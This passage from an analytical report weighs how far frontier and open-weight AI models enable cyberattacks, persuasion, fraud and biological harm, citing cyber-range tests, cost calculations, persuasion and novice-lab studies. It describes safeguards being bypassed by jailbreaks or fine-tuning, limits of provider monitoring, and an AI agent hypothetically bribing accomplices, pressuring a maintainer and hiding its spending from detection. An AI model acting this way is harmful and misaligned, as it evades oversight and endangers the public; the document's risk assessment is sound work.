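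No model that UK AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Above that, the benefit of more tokens depended on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* followed five models up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at that point. The other two, Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview, were improving so slowly that, at the same rate, ten times as many tokens would have added less than a third of a step. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. UK AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

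Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. On a set of very hard academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points if they learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points if they didn't. Hacking usually provides this kind of feedback. For example, an attacker who tries a password can see whether it works, but someone growing bacteria may have to wait days to learn that a step went wrong.

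### What a run costs

UK AISI worked out these prices from what the developers charge:

| Model | Weights | Range run of 100 million tokens | One narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | closed | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | closed | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task price comparisons are between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. UK AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

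A range run costs much less than 100 million output tokens would, probably because most of its tokens are earlier text that the harness resends to the model at each step, and providers charge less for input, especially repeated input. At $85 a run, $1 million pays for more than 11,700 attempts. The same amount would pay for about 840,000 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did not get as far on The Last Ones as Sonnet 4.5 did, so most of those attempts would probably end early.

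### Trying again

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, 22 attempts give a chance of about 90 per cent and cost $1,870 at $85 each.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for a 90% chance | Cost at $85 each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | $595 |
| 10% | 22 | $1,870 |
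| 1% | 230 | $19,550 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | $195,670 |
| 0 | no number is enough | – |

On these assumptions, spending the price of a house makes even an unreliable model dangerous. But the example uses the price of the Opus models, and Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which matches p = 0.1, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to over 40 per cent.

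An attacker with a fixed sum also has to choose between one long attempt and several short ones, while one with unlimited money can make many long attempts. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten attempts raised average success from 65.7 to 72.0 per cent on terminal tasks, and from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent on software repairs. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting, and three of them did worse on difficult mathematics. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 10 million tokens each would probably all fail, since each would have a third of the minimum.

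### An expensive test on unsolved mathematics

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Epoch AI has tested how well repeated attempts work on 68 unsolved problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conditions favour the model, because nobody is working against it and it can check its proofs, which it has to write in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step.

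In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI gave each model one attempt at each of 68 math problems, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems and used more than $220,000 in computing, about eleven times the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the fixed-budget run.

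The true ratio is probably less extreme. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that Astra's price wasn't public when they ran the test, so their software calculated its spending at an older model's price. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, but the solution cost $405, so they didn't count it in the score.

The successes were concentrated on a few problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved, and failed in all 172 attempts at 56 others that it tried two to five times each. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 solutions would have been spread over about a dozen problems. The two solutions to one problem, which Erdős first posed in 1931, also used essentially the same argument, and the six solutions to another used only three different arguments.

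Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that spending more money produces more solutions. This conclusion is fair, since Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts, and four of its solutions cost more than $300. Extra attempts helped with problems just within its ability but, at least at this scale, not with most of the others.

Better models may help with those. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. It doesn't give the cost of those proofs, so we can't tell how much was due to a better model and how much to a bigger budget.

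### Why a real target is harder

Company networks probably differ in the same way as the mathematical problems. Suppose a model succeeds 20 per cent of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half, so its average success rate is 10 per cent. An attacker who doesn't care which company suffers can try 22 different companies once each and has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker who wants to damage one particular company has only about a 50 per cent chance after 22 attempts, and more attempts can't raise it above 50 per cent. Money is therefore more useful to a criminal looking for any victim than to someone who wants to shut down a specific hospital.

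Using several models would make the attempts less alike. When AISI had several frontier models look for weaknesses in a copy of a live system, the models had different strengths. But models trained on similar material probably share many blind spots.

Unlike mathematical problems, defended systems can also change between attempts. A failed attempt may show defenders which password or flaw the attacker was using, and they can change or fix it. Suppose, for example, that the chance of success starts at 10 per cent and halves after every failure. The attacker's total chance of success then never exceeds about 19 per cent, however many attempts they pay for. Defenders can spend money on models too. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes using them to strengthen systems, spot intruders and automate the response.

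There are also targets that a given model can't break into at all. AISI built a range called Zero Energy, with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Yet Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

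The successful runs were cheap, with a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours, and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Spending a few hundred dollars on a newer model achieved more against this target than every attempt with Sol.

The range was still easier than a well-defended company. It ran automatic protection software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and a badly configured router let the models skip a stage by faking connections from inside the network. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.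 AISI thinks a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide could improve the results.

### What cash buys slowly or not at all

AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards off, and a customer can't get that access just by paying. Anthropic vets customers for Mythos, for example, and can turn away a rich one who has no convincing reason to want the model. Someone could bribe an employee of an approved organisation or buy a stolen account, but the developer could close the account in the middle of an attack.

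A few chips are easy to rent and are enough for many uses of an open-weight model. Thousands of chips in one place require electricity, cooling, a building and technicians, and suppliers may have sold their stock months ahead. A higher offer might move a buyer up the queue, but it would also make the buyer more conspicuous. Most of the attacks described so far wouldn't need that many chips, though serious retraining might.

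An AI with an unlimited budget could easily hire accomplices, but it would have trouble finding ones it could trust. Conti could afford its staff, but a disgruntled affiliate still leaked its manuals. Higher pay may keep people loyal for a while, but they can also infer from it how valuable their information is to the police or a rival.

Practical skill takes time to acquire, even for a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. An attacker could hire someone who already has it, but that brings back the problem of trust.

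Heavy spending is also hard to hide. Large payments may attract banks' attention, cloud companies notice unusual bills, and thousands of attempts leave many traces at the target. AISI caught its own test agents through their unusual traffic. Running an open-weight model on private chips doesn't hide the attack from the victim. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may have to make fewer attempts than the budget allows.

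### How would a person spend the same money?

For a small job, whether a model is cheaper than a human expert depends mostly on the model's success rate. An expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $1,200 at about $60 an hour. At $85 an attempt, a model costs $850 per success on average if it succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and $8,500 if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If the expert always succeeds, the model is cheaper only when its success rate is above about 7 per cent.

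With $1 million, a person could employ the Conti manager's 81 staff for nearly seven months. The staff could research victims, negotiate ransoms and change the plan when something went wrong. A person could also pay an employee of the target for a password, which might work where thousands of attempts from outside had failed. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet could offer the same bribe by email, but it couldn't meet the employee and might be worse than a person at judging whether the reply came from the police.

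Most attackers would be wise to split the money between people and models, and to spend somewhat more on people than token prices suggest. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of the British government's use of models to check its own code, reports that agents flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them. The best findings still depended heavily on experts who could divide up the problem and understand the wider context. An attacker who bought a hundred times as many tokens would need more of that expertise, or agents good enough to replace it.

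A lone attacker may not need a large budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost less than paying a professional for three hours. If an attacker could get that model without its safeguards, money would hardly limit a single attack, and most of an unlimited budget would go toward attacking more targets.

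## Could a model cause serious harm outside computers?

An attack on a computer network can hurt people who have never used it, such as patients at a hospital that loses its surgery computers. But someone who wants to kill large numbers of people usually has to make something, move it and set it off. A model can only produce text, so it needs a machine or a person to do the physical work.

### Using machines and buying goods

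A model could cause physical damage most directly by attacking machines that are already controlled over a network. An intruder who controls a power station's computers may be able to stop a pump or open a valve without anybody's help. Mythos Preview sometimes completed an attack of this kind on AISI's Cooling Tower range. However, real plants often have mechanical protection that no computer can switch off, such as a valve that opens automatically when the pressure gets too high.

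A model with a payment card can also order goods and services. Ordinary purchases are easy, but sellers of dangerous materials usually want to know who the customer is and what the materials are for. Someone also has to receive the materials and know how to use them.

The model also has to find out how the work went. A program returns an error message within seconds, but a human helper may do the job badly and report that it went well, or leave out a detail that an expert would have noticed. The model can ask for photographs, but it may not know which ones to ask for.

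### Can a model talk people into things?

Models are very good at persuading strangers in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford, compared several models with increasingly skilled human persuaders over nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change they saw after a chat about something unrelated.

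| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two long sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the model would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still lost to the model. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

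The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. They replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. People changed their views more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing which persuaders were making things up.

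In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the model increased the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

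These effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### From opinions to fraud, recruitment and violence

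The study probably applies best to fraud. A scammer also talks to strangers by text, needs only one decision from them, and doesn't mind if they regret it a week later. But the researchers paid people to stay in the conversation, whereas a scammer has to get a reply first. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller loss than emptying a savings account. Some of the most profitable frauds depend little on argument. In business email compromise, for example, the victim pays because the request seems to come from a manager, and a long message full of facts might make the request look less genuine.

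Recruiting accomplices for a serious crime is harder. The recruit has to accept the risk of prison, keep the secret and still be willing weeks later, when much of one conversation's effect may have faded. A model could keep talking to the recruit, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last. They also warn that models, though more persuasive than human strangers, may not be more persuasive than people the listener already knows and trusts. Someone joining a dangerous plot would presumably want to know who was asking. When Mythos 5 pressed a software maintainer to approve its code, a much less dangerous request, the maintainer refused.

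A model can make up for a low success rate by contacting more people, but this also makes it more likely to be detected. Suppose, using invented figures, that it asks a million people to help with something plainly criminal and one in 100,000 agrees. It would have ten accomplices, some of whom may be undercover police officers. If one person in 1,000 reports the message, there would also be 1,000 complaints against it.

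Incitement requires fewer people to cooperate, since one reader in a very large audience may be enough. The experiments measured average changes of opinion on policy, so we can learn almost nothing from them about the rare person who is already close to violence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Models make messages cheap to produce, but social networks and messaging services can still close the accounts that send them.

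Developers also test whether models can organise propaganda. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test of how well models plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A simulation can show that a model is good at organising such a campaign, but not whether a real audience would believe it.

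### Paying for the work

A model that can pay people has less need to persuade them. Most physical jobs are innocent, and a courier doesn't expect to be told why a customer wants a parcel moved. A model with money and an email account could place such an order much as any remote customer does. The ransomware group Conti hired some of its programmers without telling them the real purpose of their work.

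A chemist or biologist skilled enough to do dangerous work, however, may well recognise what it is for. If the employer hides the purpose, the workers can't use their own judgement to correct a bad plan, so the plan has to be right from the start. Telling them the purpose means the employer again has to trust them.

A human organiser can visit the workshop, watch somebody work and notice that a supposed expert is bluffing, but an agent has to rely on what its helpers send it, however much money it has. It could hire a manager to check their work, but then it would have to trust the manager.

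### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model could try to guide a beginner instead of hiring an expert. This would matter a great deal in biology, where even Aum Shinrikyo's scientists failed for lack of practical skill. Models have much of the written knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology test that includes pictures, compared with an expert average of 0.221. But a good written answer doesn't give a beginner the manual skill to do the work or the ability to see that a batch of cells is dying.

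*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with the practical work. The study took place in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked with a virus that doesn't cause disease and attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

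Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could search the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The judges didn't know which group each sample came from.

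The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is not evidence that models help or hinder people.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 smaller steps across the tasks, and a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached 21 of them.

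Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that a beginner with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from cutting the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. The analysis gave an 85.5 per cent probability that models help at least a little, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers only decided to run it after seeing the other results.

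The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to complete the central tasks. At the success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial could easily have missed a benefit that would matter a lot if thousands of people tried.

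Participants' experiences suggest why the models didn't help more. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners had few ways to spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

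A real attacker could do better or worse than the trial's participants. The trial provided the laboratory and materials and didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project, so someone could succeed in it and still be far from able to make a weapon. But an attacker could practise for years instead of eight weeks, and could use a better model, since most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

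### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic is more concerned about newer models than this trial alone would justify. It judges them against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, defined in its system card for Mythos 5.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons, where the main barrier is a shortage of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

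Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It was much less sure about CB-2 than it had been with earlier models, and it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also placed Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and later Opus 5.5 below CB-2 but at CB-1. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

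Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, and it treats a model as passing unless it finds good evidence to the contrary. The classification therefore doesn't mean that anyone has watched a beginner make a weapon with Claude's help.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than any team with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

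This is impressive, but there were only six teams and all of them used Mythos 5, so nobody can tell how far behind the non-specialists would have been without it. The teams also only wrote plans. Anthropic concedes that it couldn't test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Exercises in planning attacks gave less alarming results. Five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry exercise, seven chemists who used the model had a significant advantage over three who had only the internet, though ten people are too few to measure how large it was. Their plans looked plausible but depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, problems the model couldn't solve.

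Experts who tested the model on biology found that it tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, gave over-optimistic estimates and sometimes went ahead with a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Some of its mistakes would have ruined the work if nobody had caught them. In chemistry, the model could contribute more when the user knew more.

That may explain most of the difference between Anthropic's warning and the laboratory trial. An expert can recognise a wrong DNA sequence and ignore it, while a beginner orders the wrong material and loses a week.

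It doesn't explain CB-1, though, because people with a basic technical background are roughly the people Hong and colleagues tested. Anthropic's evidence for CB-1 comes from newer models, but it is mostly written tests, planning exercises and experts' opinions. Anthropic says that models tend to do worse in real work than in tests. CB-1 is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't measure how many more beginners would succeed. Repeating the trial with Mythos 5 would be a much better test of that than another set of written questions.

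Anthropic also sets the thresholds and makes the final judgement, although outside experts take part in its tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, wants third-party help in developing new tests for CB-2, more exercises with human participants, and independent risk assessments.

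### The model, the person and the pair

A model working alone is most likely to cause physical harm by attacking computers that people depend on, such as those in hospitals or power stations. Such an attack could reach level 3 on the damage scale, and some patients might die because a service stopped. A weapon that causes mass casualties would require skilled people, and the model would have to find them, persuade or deceive them, and judge their work from a distance. The ability to persuade described in the persuasion results would make the first conversation with them easier, but it wouldn't solve the problems of finding them and checking their work.

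One person can commit arson or a shooting without help, and a model adds little to either. Making a biological weapon is much harder, as Aum Shinrikyo found. The measured help a model gives a lone beginner is small and uncertain, at least for the models of mid-2025.

The most dangerous case is probably a well-funded group of trained scientists using a model like Mythos 5. They could do the laboratory work, recognise many of the model's mistakes and use its broad knowledge to fill gaps in their own. Anthropic thinks the model would make such a group materially more likely to succeed, although this judgement rests on work that nobody has tried in a laboratory. The group would also need the model without its biological safeguards, and Anthropic admits that a highly capable state would have a significant chance of getting it, for example by stealing the weights.

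## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A group that wanted Mythos 5 without its biological safeguards would have to steal the weights or fool Anthropic. If Anthropic had published the weights, the group could download them and remove the safeguards itself. In a middle case, a hosting company runs an open-weight model and sells access to it.

| | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model from a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
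|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the requests? | The developer | The host, if it keeps records | Only the user |
| Who can cut the user off? | The developer | The host, but the user can switch to another | Only someone who can get at the machines |
| Can the user remove the safeguards? | No, only get around them | Depends on the host | Yes |
| Can the developer undo the release? | Yes | No | No |
| What hardware does the user need? | An ordinary computer | An ordinary computer | Anything from one graphics card to dozens of data-centre chips |

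Someone who wants to do as much damage as possible with a closed model therefore needs the developer to agree or not to notice. In the testing incidents of 2026, the developers had switched off the filters themselves, which they would be unlikely to do for a stranger. Someone running an open-weight model on private machines needs nobody's agreement, and the victim may be the first outsider to notice the misuse.

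### What can a provider stop?

A developer can withdraw a closed model long after launch, and a government can order it to. In June 2026 a US order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about 18 days. In the same month the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2. No order could withdraw that model in the same way, because even if a government forced a website to delete the weights, everyone who had already downloaded them would still have a working copy.

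A provider can switch off a model for everyone more easily than it can find the one customer who is using it to attack somebody. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts only after the group had broken into several organisations. Each of the group's conversations with Claude showed only a fragment of an attack. Attacks can also finish before a provider reacts, as when the ShinyHunters affiliates took their access tokens in under two days. Even a provider with complete records may not understand them in time. OpenAI, for example, was slow to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack.

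A banned customer can also switch to another company's model. The FortiGate attacker used models from at least two companies, and researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Monitoring by the provider still helps a lot against a long operation. A ban in the third week of an attack takes the model away from the attackers while they are still relying on it, and the provider's records can identify victims who don't know they were attacked. If GTG-1002 had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, no provider could have warned the organisations it attacked.

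### What does it take to run an open model?

The largest open models need far more hardware than most people own. Kimi K3 needs at least eight servers with eight graphics chips each, according to NeuronFeed. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent (an invented price), all 64 cost about $4,600 a day. The $10,000 budget RAND assigns to a lone professional hacker would cover about two days. A crime syndicate could afford a few months, and someone with an unlimited budget could run the model for as long as they wanted.

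In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year. That finding concerned general ability, so it may not hold for hacking.

Until then, a poor attacker will probably rent access from a host. A host can keep records, add its own filters and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. But several hosts may offer the same model, and some promise to store nothing. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* explains that people who write private tests for AI models use such hosts to keep their questions from leaking, but the same promise would also appeal to an attacker.

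Users can also rent bare servers and install the model themselves. CAISI did this for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), using weights downloaded from Hugging Face. The cloud company can see the bill and the network traffic, but it doesn't normally read what its customer asks the model. CAISI warns that the same tests on a hosted copy might give different results, especially for safeguards.

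### Do open models refuse to help?

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals didn't help much, and often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused CAISI's ten exploit development tasks, which stated no criminal purpose. A security tester might legitimately ask for the same work, so users can easily avoid refusals based on obvious bad intent without trying to. The model also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than US models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

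Kimi K3 was no more likely to refuse in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It completed three of them at least once, which is Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulations, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and tested its own product for the comparison, so the contrast with Claude needs independent confirmation. The finding about GLM-5.3 is easier to believe because Irregular also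 had no trouble getting the model to carry out attacks.

These tests also understate how easily someone could misuse the models. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place and only varied the requests. A private user can fine-tune those refusals away, so the published model would not be safe even if it had refused every harmful request in the tests.

### Can a developer make a model safe before publishing it?

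A developer can at least try to find out how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI did this before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model for harm, as a well-equipped attacker might. They had it practise tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and capture-the-flag hacking tasks in a programming environment.

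Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 and rated below "High" in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it wasn't a substantial advance on them. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release the model.

This is a much better test than checking whether an unmodified model refuses dangerous requests. But OpenAI had to finish its attempt before the launch, while an attacker can keep trying for years and use training methods that don't exist yet. The comparison with existing open models is also a weak safeguard if every developer uses it. Ten releases could each pass because they add only a little to what people can already download, yet together add a great deal. The good result for gpt-oss doesn't carry over to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically to find software flaws,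 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered a training set first with a list of suspicious terms and then with a classifier that checked the documents containing them. This added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full set.

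The filtered models knew much less than unfiltered models about topics related to biological threats but did just as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about these threats, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training by earlier methods, which often failed within a few dozen steps.

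A filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers gave it that information, so an agent with a browser could look up what the filter removed. The researchers' models were also tiny compared with Kimi K3, and they measured knowledge mainly with test questions, so nobody can be sure how well the result applies to a large model doing real work. An attacker with unlimited money could train on more than 300 million tokens, if enough suitable text exists. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology, because a model that writes and repairs programs well has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

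Chinese developers are nevertheless trying something similar. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high general ranking is therefore an even worse guide to how well it attacks networks. Alibaba went further and didn't publish the weights of its latest full-size Qwen model. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing the material from training "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not a complete solution.

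None of this affects GLM-5.3, whose weights have been public since August. Z.ai delayed publishing them for two weeks while it tested the model's safety controls and warned organisations about flaws.

### How far behind are open models?

An attacker who can't get a closed model without its safeguards has to wait for an open one that is as good. UK AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the wait was 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure came from its narrow tasks and the 7-month figure from its cyber ranges, which it considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI independently found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older at hacking and one six months older in general ability.

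Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed models in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The most recent figure for hacking is larger. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier.

The gap may be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from November, estimates it at up to nine months. It explains that the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and that closed developers have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

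Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, the gap would be closer to eight months. Memorisation could explain part of the difference. In Irregular's tests on finding flaws planted in open-source software, GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, though. Some hosts used for private tests may also run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

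OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models lag by six or seven months, one with similar hacking ability would appear in March or April 2027; a nine-month lag would move that to June. These dates assume that someone able to build such a model will also choose to publish it, which is less certain than it was in the summer.

### Can defenders use the delay?

If defenders get the best models a few months before attackers have anything as good, they could use that time to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic gave this reason for restricting Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues say that those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

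According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, an early version of Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release. Attackers have traditionally had an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them. Mozilla argues that cheap searching reduces that advantage. If a machine can find nearly every flaw that a human expert could, defenders can use it to find those flaws and remove them for good.

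But finding a flaw protects people only once the fix reaches their computers. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because attackers compare the old code with the new to see what changed. This used to be slow work for specialists. A 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant found that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of 25 flaws, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*.

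Anthropic gave several of its models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code on web pages. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It finished the first within an hour of receiving the fix, which would have been 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox reached users. It also produced eight attacks from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, for which it had no source code. Opus 4.8, a weaker model already on general sale, produced two of the Firefox exploits with its safeguards off.

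By October, an open model could attack the whole browser. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a release of Firefox and the public changes made to its code since then. For all six releases they tried, the model produced an attack that could read files on a user's computer when the user opened a web page. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

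*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), by the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the six releases came out between 17 September and 26 October and that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. To escape the browser's sandbox, GLM-5.3 also needed an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers reported it.

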